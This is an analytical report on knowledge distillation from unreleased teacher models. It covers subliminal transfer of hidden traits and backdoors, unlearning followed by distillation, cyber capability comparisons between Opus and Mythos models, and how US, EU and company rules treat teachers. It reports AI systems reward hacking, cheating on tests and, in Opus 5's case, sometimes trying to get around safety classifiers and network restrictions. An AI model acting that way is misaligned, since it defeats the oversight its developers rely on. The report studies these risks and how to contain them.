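Liminal training worked less well in some cases than on average. Gemma still acquired 4 points of preference from maths reasoning, down from 13 without the training. Llama's improvement in maths was 7 points smaller with it. Still, liminal training was more consistent than the alternatives the researchers tried. Paraphrasing the prompts often left the preference in place, and freezing the student's early layers reduced it only partly and lost more of the maths skill.

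Kitkana and Arora found that the same technique did little in the digit experiment, where students recognised 49 percent of digits with it and 55 percent without it. Its penalty slowed the trait's transfer at first, but the student caught up as the penalty faded. Removing the slight lean towards the trait worked much better, but it requires a way to measure the trait, so it only helps developers who already know what to look for.

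Liminal training also depends on the student starting as a usable model whose behaviour is worth preserving. A developer who distils during pre-training has no such model to keep the student close to.

Changing the teacher may be the most dependable remedy. Askin and colleagues restored misaligned students by training them further with an aligned teacher, and the students' behavior also improved well beyond the subjects covered in that training. Using a teacher built from a different pre-trained model should also weaken the purely statistical signals, but it could make distillation less effective. Li and colleagues found that on-policy distillation can fail when a teacher reasons too differently from its student.

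### Which unreleased teachers this concerns

The evidence is strongest for a teacher that is closely related to its student. DeepSeek-V4's specialist teachers are the clearest candidates because they and the student probably started from the same pre-trained checkpoint, which would make them similar to the pairs in which hidden traits passed most easily. DeepSeek also compared probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which gives a trait more ways to pass than text alone. If the programming specialist had learned to cheat on its tests, removing every example of cheating from the training prompts might not have kept the habit out of V4.

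Cursor and the developers of GLM-5 also used versions of the student as teachers. These teachers attract less attention than a large secret model, and a company may not think of an intermediate checkpoint as a separate model that needs safety tests.

The theorem does not apply to Llama 4 Behemoth and Maverick, because Behemoth was far larger and the two could not have shared starting parameters. The experiments with models of different sizes suggest that little would pass between them through unrelated text. But Maverick learned from Behemoth's probabilities during pre-training, on vastly more data than any of these experiments used. That data would have included subjects Behemoth had preferences about, and its probabilities would have reflected those preferences, so its dispositions could have passed to Maverick without any subliminal effect.

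For most commercial models, outsiders can't tell whether the teacher and the public model share a pre-trained checkpoint. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has disclosed this about its unreleased teachers. Knowing it would help more in judging the risk of subliminal learning than knowing the teacher's size.

No developer appears to have published a test for hidden traits in an unreleased teacher and the public model it trained. The nearest evidence is a study of reward hacking in a production training pipeline, cited by Askin and colleagues. In that study, filtering out the episodes of hacking did not remove the misalignment that followed. Dubiński and colleagues say they have not established how much their results matter for commercial training. Real datasets are larger and more varied than theirs and may overlap in subject with the trait, which they think could make the transfer stronger.

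## What a developer can keep from passing to the student

Dangerous skills should be easier to keep out of a student than hidden traits, because the developer usually knows which skills it is worried about. It also chooses the student's prompts, decides which of the teacher's answers to use, and can alter the teacher beforehand. In principle, a company could use distillation as a filter, keeping a teacher that can break into software private and releasing a student that has learned almost everything else.

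### Choosing the prompts and filtering the answers

The simplest measure is never to ask the teacher about the dangerous subject, and to discard any answer that touches on it. This is easier with a teacher's text than with text from the web. Suppose one in 10,000 of a billion web documents is hazardous, and a classifier catches 99 percent of those but also flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. It removes 99,000 hazardous documents and misses 1,000, while also removing about 10 million harmless ones. Many of those harmless documents will be about biology or computer security, which customers want the model to know about. A developer that picks the prompts can avoid most of this problem, because few of the teacher's answers will be hazardous.

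Earlier experiments give some reason to think that leaving out a subject keeps most of its specialised facts from passing to the student when the student trains only on text. CTGT's student learned finance from a censored teacher without acquiring the censorship, and backdoors mostly failed to pass when no prompt contained the trigger. Rare facts pass poorly even when a developer wants them to.

General skill is harder to filter. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless-looking outputs from a strong model can raise an open model's hazardous skill, closing about 40 percent of the gap to an unrestricted frontier model. A filter that checks only whether each answer is dangerous in itself will miss these outputs.

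Filtering text also does little to stop a student from learning from its teacher's probabilities. In Hinton's experiment, the student recognised handwritten 3s even though the researchers had removed every 3 from its training images. Filters that screen data for its meaning fail against subliminal learning, in which a student picks up its teacher's traits from data that seems unrelated to them.

Companies publish very little about what they filter. Anthropic writes that it cleaned and filtered Claude Opus 5's training data with methods "including deduplication and classification", but doesn't list the subjects it removed or give the filter's error rate.

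### Removing the skill from the teacher first

Filtering leaves the teacher's skill intact, so a developer may prefer to remove it from the teacher before training the student. Training a model to lose a capability is called unlearning. The usual methods only suppress the capability, and a little fine-tuning on relevant material brings it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that distilling the model into a student after unlearning makes the capability much harder to restore.

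The researchers began with two small models whose wanted and unwanted skills were easy to separate. The first had 100 million parameters and was trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean. They aimed to remove its ability in Korean. The second had 300 million parameters and could do all four arithmetic operations, and they aimed to remove multiplication and division. For comparison, they trained a version of each model, called the oracle, that had never seen the unwanted material.

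Their first experiment shows why suppression fails. They trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only oracle until the two gave almost identical probabilities on both English and Korean text. Then they fine-tuned both on Korean, and the bilingual model learned the language much faster than the oracle. A third model, which started from random parameters and imitated the same oracle, learned about as slowly as the oracle. All three behaved alike before the fine-tuning, but the bilingual model still had a good deal of Korean stored in its parameters.

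A company with a dangerous teacher has no oracle to imitate, so the practical method makes a rough substitute:

1. **Suppress.** The developer fine-tunes the teacher on small sets of wanted and unwanted examples.
2. **Distil.** A fresh student with random parameters learns to match the suppressed teacher's probabilities on the ordinary training text. Nobody has to remove the Korean from that text.
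3. **Attack.** The researchers fine-tune the student on the unwanted material at ten different learning rates, and record the best result an attacker could get.

For the first step, Lee and colleagues mainly used a method called MaxEnt, whose loss is

$$L = L_{\text{uniform}} + L_{\text{retain}}$$

The teacher's training loss has two terms. The first pushes the model towards giving every token equal probability on unwanted text, here Korean, and the second is the ordinary loss on wanted text, here English. Training raised the model's loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38 and its loss on English only from 4.94 to 4.99. A model that gave all of the roughly 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would have a loss of about 12.45. The suppressed teacher's predictions therefore contained almost no information about Korean that a student trained from scratch could learn.

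Suppression was less selective in arithmetic. Accuracy fell from 87 to 1 percent on multiplication and division, but also from 87.5 to 79.5 percent on addition and subtraction.

The distilled students relearned far more slowly than the suppressed teachers, and in some cases about as slowly as the oracle. The result depended on how well the teacher's unlearning had worked. A different unlearning method left the arithmetic teacher with only 62 percent accuracy on the wanted operations and 7 percent on the unwanted ones, and its student was less resistant to relearning.

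Training a student from random parameters costs about as much as pre-training a model. To reduce the cost, the researchers also tried starting from a damaged copy of the suppressed teacher:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise of the kind developers use to initialise a new model, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to destroy, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, every parameter shrinks to 40 percent of its value and gains a little noise. Distillation then repairs the model until it recovers 95 percent of the teacher's performance on the skills the developer wants to keep, or has trained on the pre-training data once.

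The researchers measured robustness on a scale from plain unlearning to perfect filtering:

$$R = \frac{P_{\text{student}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

$P$ is performance on the unwanted skill after the attack, and "filtered" means a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. Suppose that after the attack, the unlearned model reaches 80 percent accuracy at multiplication, the filtered model 20 percent and the student 35 percent. Then $R$ is 0.75, so the student has three quarters of the protection that perfect filtering would give.

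Greater damage made the student more robust but took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the student matched the filtered model with 60 to 80 percent of its training compute, and the developer had to label only 0.01 percent of the pre-training data as wanted or unwanted. The researchers counted compute in training steps, which leaves out the compute used to run the teacher. A teacher of the same size would add about a third to the compute for each step, so the overall reduction may be small. The reduction in labelling is much larger, and it addresses the part of perfect filtering that Lee and colleagues consider impractical at scale.

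The method worked less well on a real model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The researchers tried to remove knowledge covered by the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a benchmark of questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the student resisted relearning better than a model that had only gone through unlearning. But its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell from 55 to 49 percent, and other unlearning methods offered a similar trade-off. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the setting used on the small models, the MMLU score fell to 25 percent, the same as guessing.

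Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little repair. They distilled on 300 million tokens, or 0.015 percent of what Google used to pre-train the model, whereas the small models had needed 20 to 35 percent of their pre-training data at $\alpha = 0.6$. They expect a large developer to do better, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

This precaution adds little work for a company that already plans to distil a large teacher, because suppression takes only a short period of fine-tuning. But it depends on two conditions that many known cases of distillation don't meet. The student has to start from scratch or nearly so, whereas R1's students started from pretrained models that had knowledge of their own. The student must also learn only from the suppressed teacher. Meta trained Maverick on a mixture of soft and hard targets. If a developer did that after unlearning, the student would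 learn directly from real documents on the dangerous subject what the teacher no longer revealed.

The developer must also be able to separate the dangerous skill from the useful ones. English and Korean share little, but the model got worse at addition when the researchers removed multiplication. Finding a security flaw in a program requires the same understanding of code as fixing an ordinary bug.

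Work on subliminal learning, led by Alex Cloud, found that hidden traits pass most easily between models that share starting parameters. A randomly initialised student should therefore also be less likely to pick up its teacher's undetected preferences. A partly damaged copy of the teacher would offer less protection because it keeps some of the teacher's parameters.

### Leaving out the relevant training

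A developer can also try to keep a skill from the student by not training it in that skill. The most detailed published evidence is Anthropic's comparisons of its public Claude Opus models with its more restricted Mythos models. These documents do not establish that Anthropic distilled any Opus model from a Mythos model. Anthropic has disclosed that unreleased models wrote some of Opus 5's synthetic data, but it hasn't named them. The comparisons are still useful because a company building a filtered student would want the same outcome, a public model with strong general ability but weak hacking skills.

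Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026, a week after it announced that it was withholding Mythos Preview. During training, Anthropic "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi relays the scores from two tests. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, Opus 4.7 scored 73 percent, its predecessor Opus 4.6 scored 74, and Mythos Preview scored 83. The gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview was much larger on a test of writing Firefox exploits, which are programs that use a flaw in the browser to take control. Mythos Preview produced a full exploit in 72 percent of attempts and Opus 4.7 in 1.2 percent.

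Opus 4.7 was better than Opus 4.6 at ordinary programming but scored about the same on CyberGym, which suggests that Anthropic's efforts to hold back its cyber skills had some effect. They did not hold back every part of those skills, since Opus 4.7 made partial progress on the Firefox exploits in 45.2 percent of attempts, twice the rate of Opus 4.6.

The next two Opus models improved quickly. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company avoided training either Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 on cyber tasks, but Opus 5 "improved substantially" on them as it became generally more capable. The scores below come from tests with the safeguards switched off.

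| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: programs in which the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: programs the model took control of | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: attempts that produced a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

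Opus 5 was as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. The two models were about equal in general ability, with scores of 162.1 and 161.3 on Anthropic's capabilities index, a difference well within the margin of error. Something specific to exploitation therefore held Opus 5 back. Thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* attributes this partly to Anthropic avoiding the relevant training.

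The missing cyber training probably explains part of Opus 5's lower exploit scores, but that can't be confirmed from the scores alone. Anthropic also found that Opus 5 tended to get stuck checking its own work on long, open-ended tasks, which could have lowered the scores too. To isolate the effect of the missing training, Anthropic would have to train a second Opus 5 with the cyber tasks included.

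Whatever caused the gap, it narrowed quickly. The Opus line's score on the Firefox test rose from 1.2 percent in April to 52.4 percent in July, though the two scores are comparable only if the set-up stayed the same. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release, had scored 72 percent. So leaving out cyber training delayed the skill by months at most, because much of it came with better programming and reasoning. The strongest models also kept improving, and Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests.

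The UK government's AI Security Institute found a smaller gap than Anthropic did. It tested early versions of Opus 5 on simulated company networks and judged the model about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Opus 5 completed one attack from start to finish in 8 of 10 attempts. On a better-defended network that no model had beaten, it got one step further than any other model but completed fewer steps on average than the Mythos models.

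The two sets of results are compatible. The institute's networks had outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, and they had no human defenders. Attacking them depends more on persistence and planning than on writing a new exploit for a modern browser. Anthropic seems to have kept Opus 5 behind at the rarer skill of writing such exploits, but the persistence and planning it didn't hold back are enough to attack a small, badly secured business once the attacker is inside its network.

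### Testing the student before release

Since every measure so far can fail, a developer needs to test what the student can do. It can test several versions from different points in training, including a "helpful-only" one without safeguards. Anthropic did this for Opus 5's biology tests and reported the highest score from any version.

Knowing about a stronger model made those tests less thorough. Anthropic ran only automated tests and skipped expert red-teaming (in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model) and trials with human participants, because it judged that Opus 5 did not go beyond Mythos 5. This is reasonable if the company has tested the stronger model thoroughly, but any mistake in testing it carries over to the assessment of the weaker one.

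Second, comparing Opus 5 with the stronger model, Mythos 5, revealed a difference that the automated tests had missed. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on those tests and slightly better on some, scoring 0.59 to Mythos 5's 0.56 on a set of virology questions with images. Anthropic then gave each model 24 hours and a $10,000 budget to plan the design of 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. One run of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs after abandoning part of the goal, and another delivered nothing.

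With only three runs and an early version of Opus 5, the result is suggestive at best. It still shows how short tests can make two models look equal when they differ on long projects. Here, short tests alone would have overstated the public model's ability. They would understate the ability of a student that did badly on short questions but had picked up its teacher's persistence, and a tester who had never seen the teacher at work might not think to run the longer test.

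A developer also can't tell from behavioural tests whether a skill is gone or only suppressed. In Lee and colleagues' first experiment, the model that had imitated the oracle would have seemed to know no Korean in any ordinary test, yet it relearned the language quickly. Before publishing a student's parameters, a developer therefore has to attack the student by fine-tuning it on the dangerous subject and measuring how fast the skill returns. If the student relearns slowly, an attacker needs more data and computing time, but the student is not immune, since even the oracle eventually learned Korean.

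Random samples easily miss rare behaviour, but someone who had already seen it in the teacher could build tests around the situations that provoke it. For example, Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5 and found that the model tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions, about the same rate as Mythos 5. The similar rates don't show that Opus 5 learned this behaviour from Mythos 5, since the two models share much of their training.

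### Whether to release a filtered student or the whole model

A developer with a dangerous model can keep it internal and release a filtered student, or release the model itself with classifiers that block dangerous requests. Anthropic did the latter with Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5.

The main argument for a filtered student is that nobody can extract a skill the model doesn't have. Classifiers can be bypassed, and Anthropic writes that it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on many different tasks. A public bug bounty had found none for Fable 5 in more than 1,000 hours of testing, but the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Classifiers also offer no protection once people can download a model, so removing the skill is the only one of these protections that remains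 for an open-weight model.

Filtering the student would also limit what outsiders could gain by distilling it. Anthropic warns that outsiders who distill Fable 5 could spread near-frontier capabilities in models without appropriate safeguards. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers were deliberately cautious and also caught harmless questions about biology and chemistry. A student that lacked some of the dangerous knowledge would need fewer such blocks, which could benefit ordinary users. The developer could still offer the teacher to vetted defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

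The case against filtering starts with Opus 5's scores, which may suggest that hacking skill grows out of general programming ability. If it does, a developer can keep that skill out of a student for long only by making the student worse at programming, and customers would then buy a competitor's model. A filter also works only on dangers the developer has identified. Because the teacher is unreleased, outside researchers can't compare it with the student to check what the filter missed.

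Classifiers are easier to adjust after release than the model itself. If someone finds a jailbreak, the developer can retrain the classifier within days without changing the model. It can also loosen the rules when they block too much. For Opus 5, Anthropic decided to allow searches for flaws in source code, which mostly help programmers secure their own software, while still blocking searches in compiled programs, which attackers use more often. Removing the skill from the model would have taken it away from programmers as well as attackers. The company can also lift some restrictions only for verified security professionals.

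The better choice depends on the danger and on how the developer releases the model. Filtering and unlearning suit specialised knowledge that few customers need, such as how to produce a particular pathogen, and they matter most for models that people can download. They suit hacking much less well, because too much of the skill comes from abilities that the developer wants to sell. A company can also combine the two approaches, as Anthropic did when it left cyber training out of Opus 5 and still added classifiers that block exploit writing. This suggests that Anthropic didn't think leaving out the training was enough.

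## How law and company safety rules treat a model used only as a teacher

New York, California and the European Union have each written rules for the most powerful AI models. The table shows whether each set of rules covers the teacher, whether it covers the student, and whether it requires the developer to report that the teacher trained the student.

| Rule | Does it cover an unreleased teacher? | Does it cover the student? | Must the developer report the link? |
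|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Yes, if its training cost over $5 million | Partly, through a published testing protocol |
| RAISE Act as amended, from January 2027 | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations | Only if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations | No |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations | Only if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations | No |
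| EU AI Act | Unclear | Yes, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations | Partly, on a public form that doesn't ask for the teacher's name |

### The clause New York dropped

New York came closest to regulating distillation directly. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as legislators passed it in June 2025, defined a frontier model as any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, or any model made by "applying knowledge distillation" to one of those, if the student's own computing cost more than $5 million. A student could therefore count as a frontier model even if its own training used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

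According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), the clause extended the Act to smaller models derived from large ones but came with a high cost threshold for developers. Only companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models had any duties, so small companies were exempt.

The bill also had gaps. It defined knowledge distillation as a supervised learning technique in which a larger model, or its output, trains a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". Training on a teacher's text or soft targets fits that definition. Reinforcement learning with the teacher as grader probably doesn't, and lawyers could argue either way about on-policy distillation. Specialist teachers the same size as their student, which several developers used in 2026, are not "larger" models. A company could also claim that a student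 was too weak to have similar capabilities. The $5 million floor is high for distillation after pre-training. For example, Qwen's 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation would cost about $5,400 at $3 an hour.

The clause would probably not have covered even Llama 4 Behemoth, whose pre-training took about 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly half the threshold. Unless later training nearly doubled that total, Behemoth was not a frontier model under the bill, so Maverick was not one either.

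Two other provisions in the bill applied to the teacher itself. The bill defined "deploy" to include using a frontier model as well as offering it to others, with an exception for training or developing "the frontier model", which most naturally means that same model. On that reading, using a finished teacher to train a different model counted as deployment. The developer would have had to publish a safety protocol first, and could not have gone ahead if doing so created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or causing $1 billion in damage. The protocol also had to describe how the developer tested whether a model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that raised this risk.

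Legislators removed the distillation clause from New York's RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes to it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law firm BurgherGray had criticized the clause in January in *New York’s RAISE Act* (2026), under the heading "The Knowledge Distillation Trap". Cooley, another law firm, lists the clause's removal among the changes that copied California's approach in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The definitions that take effect on 1 January 2027 don't mention distillation, according to the text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*.

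### What New York and California require instead

New York's amended Act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) and California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) both define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Both laws cover a large enough teacher from the day its developer starts to train it, even if nobody outside the company ever uses it. Most of the duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, in which they explain how they review risks before deciding to "deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally", how they protect unreleased parameters from theft, and how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use. About every three months, they must also send the state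 a summary of any assessment of that internal risk.

Neither law specifies whether teaching another model counts as internal use. It probably does in the ordinary sense of the words, and running a teacher over trillions of tokens is surely extensive use. The definition of catastrophic risk is harder to apply to a teacher, because it requires a single incident in which a *frontier model* gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escapes control.

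Suppose a public student model below the threshold learns about a pathogen from an unreleased teacher above it, and a terrorist then uses the student to help carry out an attack. The teacher contributed to the attack, although the terrorist never used the teacher directly. A court might decide that this counts as indirect help, but the developer's lawyers could reasonably advise that the company only has to assess what the teacher itself does.

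The student's legal status depends on its own training. Both laws now define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Before deploying a frontier model, a developer must publish a report with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses, and a large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments. The report doesn't have to name the model's teachers. A student trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations needs no report. Neither law's definition of a frontier model mentions the computation a teacher uses to write training data, so a company would probably leave it out of the student's total.

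New York also bars large developers from developing a frontier model in the state unless they register by filing a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, but not its models. A regulator would therefore learn that an unreleased model had taught a public one only if the company chose to include this in its summary of internal risks. Both states exempt those summaries from public records requests.

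California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that models "behind the frontier" may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. But they narrowed the bill to exclude models below the compute threshold in order to satisfy opponents, according to the committee analysis in the California Assembly's *SB 53*. The law encourages developers to report serious incidents involving those models, but doesn't require it.

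Both states have a way to close the gap. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definition of a frontier model. Cooley notes that New York's new office can consider additional reporting requirements, and the office could use that power to ask developers to name their teacher models. BurgherGray warned that New York has no practical means of compelling a company with no presence in the United States, so it would be hard to make DeepSeek answer questions about its specialist models.

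### Whether a teacher is on the European market

The EU's duties for general-purpose models fall on companies that place such models on the market. A company does this by selling a model, but also by building it into a product of its own. Recital 97 of the AI Act, which ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems* reproduces, makes an exception for "purely internal processes" that don't affect people's rights and are not essential for providing a product or service to others. (A recital explains the purpose of an EU law and helps courts interpret it, but creates no duties by itself.)

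A developer could argue that training a student is a purely internal process. Critics could answer that the process was essential to the product, because the public student would not exist in the same form without it. This argument is convincing for a teacher like Behemoth, which supplied targets throughout Maverick's pre-training, but much less convincing for a model that wrote a few image captions.

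The largest teachers may not qualify for the exception. Under the recital, models with systemic risk, the EU's term for risks specific to the most advanced models, should always be subject to the relevant duties. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also says the exception does not apply to them. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and Behemoth's took five times that.

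But a developer has a better argument than the exception. The rule on internal processes concerns a model that a company has integrated into its own system, and in distillation only the student becomes part of the product. The teacher affects what users get, but it isn't running when they ask a question, and the developer may already have deleted it.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, points to further uncertainty about how the Act applies to internal deployment. The Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market or enters service. Apollo interprets this as covering only the period before any deployment, internal or external, so a finished teacher in regular use might not be exempt. However, the article that brings general-purpose models under the Act refers only to placing them on the market, not to putting them into service. No court has settled the point,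 and a company could reasonably argue from that wording that the Act doesn't cover models it only uses itself.

The Act also applies to some teachers because their developers originally planned to sell them in Europe. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to estimate a model's training computation before a large training run starts, and to notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect the total to pass 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A company with such a plan would therefore have to report the model early, even if it later used the model only as a teacher. A company that never planned to sell the model there could argue that it had no duty to report.

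### Teacher and student as one model

Another rule in the guidelines could cover some teachers. The Commission found it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins, partly because of distillation. It decided that a model's life starts with its large pre-training run, and that anything the same company later develops from that run is still the same model.

DeepSeek-V4's specialists and their public student probably came from one pre-trained checkpoint, so under this rule they look like stages of one model. If that model has systemic risk, the developer must assess and reduce the risk throughout the model's lifecycle, which would include the specialist stage. Hidden traits pass most easily between models this closely related, so the rule best covers the cases where the evidence of subliminal learning is strongest.

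The rule is harder to apply to Maverick. It had its own pre-training run while Behemoth was still training, which suggests that they were separate models. Someone could still argue that a distilled student is a further development of its teacher, and the guidelines give no example that settles the question.

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments from July 2025, helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. It allows a shorter assessment for a model that is no riskier than a comparable one that has already been fully assessed. A company that has fully assessed its teacher may therefore have less work to do on a weaker student, which gives it a reason to test the teacher even though the Code doesn't require it.

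### How the counting rule decides Maverick's status

Under EU law, the developer of a student model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has additional duties, including testing for dangerous capabilities, reporting serious incidents and maintaining adequate cybersecurity. Llama 4 illustrates how much these duties can depend on which operations count, although Meta released those models before the duties began and has until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but it will base its enforcement on them.

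The guidelines estimate training computation at six operations per parameter per token for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. For mixture-of-experts models like Llama 4's, the number of active parameters is the natural substitute. Behemoth's training then comes to the 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations already mentioned, and Maverick's to

$$C_{\text{Maverick}} \approx 6 \times (17\times10^{9}) \times (22\times10^{12}) \approx 2.2\times10^{24}$$

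Behemoth is far above the EU threshold. Maverick is at less than a quarter of it, if only its own training counts.

The European Commission also counts some of the teacher's work. If a developer trains a model on synthetic data that isn't public, it must include the forward passes that produced the data, even for samples it threw away. It need not include the computation that trained the teacher. At two operations per active parameter per token, running Behemoth over all of Maverick's data takes

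$$2 \times (288\times10^{9}) \times (22\times10^{12}) \approx 1.3\times10^{25}$$

Adding this to Maverick's own training gives about 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

Meta might not have to add all of it. Behemoth supplied probabilities for existing text, and the guidelines don't specify whether these are synthetic data. The computation that produced them probably counts, since the general rule is to include all computation that contributed to a model's capabilities. Codistillation is harder to account for, because Meta did most of the forward passes as part of Behemoth's own training and ran only the rest separately. The shared passes could be counted because they produced Maverick's targets, or left out because they were also part of training the teacher.

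If most of the data used shared passes, the separate ones covered at most half of the 22 trillion tokens, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The possible totals are:

| What counts towards Maverick's total | Operations | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training only | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Its own training and the separate teacher passes | At most 8.6 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Its own training and all the teacher passes | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
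| Its own training and all of Behemoth's | 5.4 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The Commission has ruled out the last row. Maverick's status therefore depends on the shared passes, which the guidelines do not address. Developers' estimates may be off by up to 30 percent, but that wouldn't settle the matter, because 1.5 × 10²⁵ minus 30 percent is still slightly above the threshold.

If regulators did not count the shared passes, a student that learned from a finished teacher could cross the threshold while an identical student made by codistillation stayed below it. That would favour codistillation, even though codistillation gives the developer no chance to test the finished teacher before the student learns from it.

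Counting the teacher's forward passes makes even less difference when the student learns from the teacher's text after pre-training. If the 800,000 examples used to train R1's students were each 10,000 tokens long, R1 would have needed about 6 × 10²⁰ operations to write them, which is less than a ten-thousandth of the EU threshold. A company can also exclude the teacher's computation from the total by publishing the data, because the guidelines don't count computation used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data.

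The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. This power can cover students that are more capable than their compute totals suggest, but someone first has to notice how capable they are.

Notification also gives the Commission some information about the teacher. A developer whose model crosses the threshold must report its estimate and explain the calculation. If the total crosses the threshold only because it includes the teacher's passes, the explanation should show that another model supplied training data. A developer whose total stays below the threshold does not have to make this notification.

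### What companies promise in their own frameworks

Company safety frameworks have more legal force than they used to. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. Neither law requires a company to promise that it will assess every model before using it as a teacher, but regulators could hold a company to that promise if it made one.

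Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) shows how one framework worked in practice. Before release, Meta tested the model without safeguards on chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control. The model reached the "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons, and Meta couldn't rule out that it also did for cybersecurity. Meta released it in July 2026 after concluding that its safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". The assessment focused on the version offered to outside programmers because it gave users the most freedom.

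Part of this procedure would work for a teacher, because Meta defines its high-risk level by what a model can do without safeguards, and a company can measure that whether or not it plans to sell the model. The final decision is poorly suited to a teacher, because many of the safeguards work by refusing users' requests or watching for patterns of misuse. An unreleased teacher has no public users, and its developer may switch off refusals to get better training data. The company would need to consider what the teacher's students could do, and whether people could download them.

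The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for an assessment if a distilled model was unexpectedly more capable, so the student, not the teacher, triggered the assessment. It also covered AI agents used only inside the company if they were a substantial advance. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework extended safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Companies revise these documents often, so the wording may have changed. Anthropic held its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before staff began using an early version widely.

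None of those triggers is the moment when one model starts to teach another. A review before wide internal use would often come early enough to catch a teacher that writes training data after it is finished, but too late in codistillation, where the teacher is still being trained. These internal reviews also concentrate on what the model might do inside the company, such as damaging its systems or accelerating its research, so a teacher could pass and still have a habit its developer wouldn't want in a public product.

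### Whether testing the student is enough

A legislator could accept all these gaps and still regulate only the student. The public uses the student, so any harm to the public through distillation has to come from the student's capabilities, which tests of the student measure directly. The teacher's dangerous capabilities may differ from the student's, because distillation may not pass them on and the student's later training may add others.

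Rules for teacher models would also cover many unremarkable ones. Developers use unreleased models to caption images, grade summaries and write practice problems. DeepSeek would have had to file more than ten reports for V4 alone. As New York's attempt at a definition shows, important teachers are hard to separate from trivial ones, and a company could redesign its training to fall outside any definition legislators chose.

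These are good arguments against requiring a full assessment of every teacher, but they are a weaker defence of the present American laws, which do not require anyone to test a student trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Maverick's own training used about 45 times less computation than that. Distillation gives a student more skill for the same amount of its own training, so a threshold based on the student's computation is most misleading for distilled models. If testing the student is supposed to be enough, the duty to test has to depend on what the student can do, as the EU's power of designation does.

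Dispositions are a better reason to examine the teacher, because testers who have seen a rare habit in it know what to look for in the student. The developer can also correct the teacher once, before using it to train a family of students.

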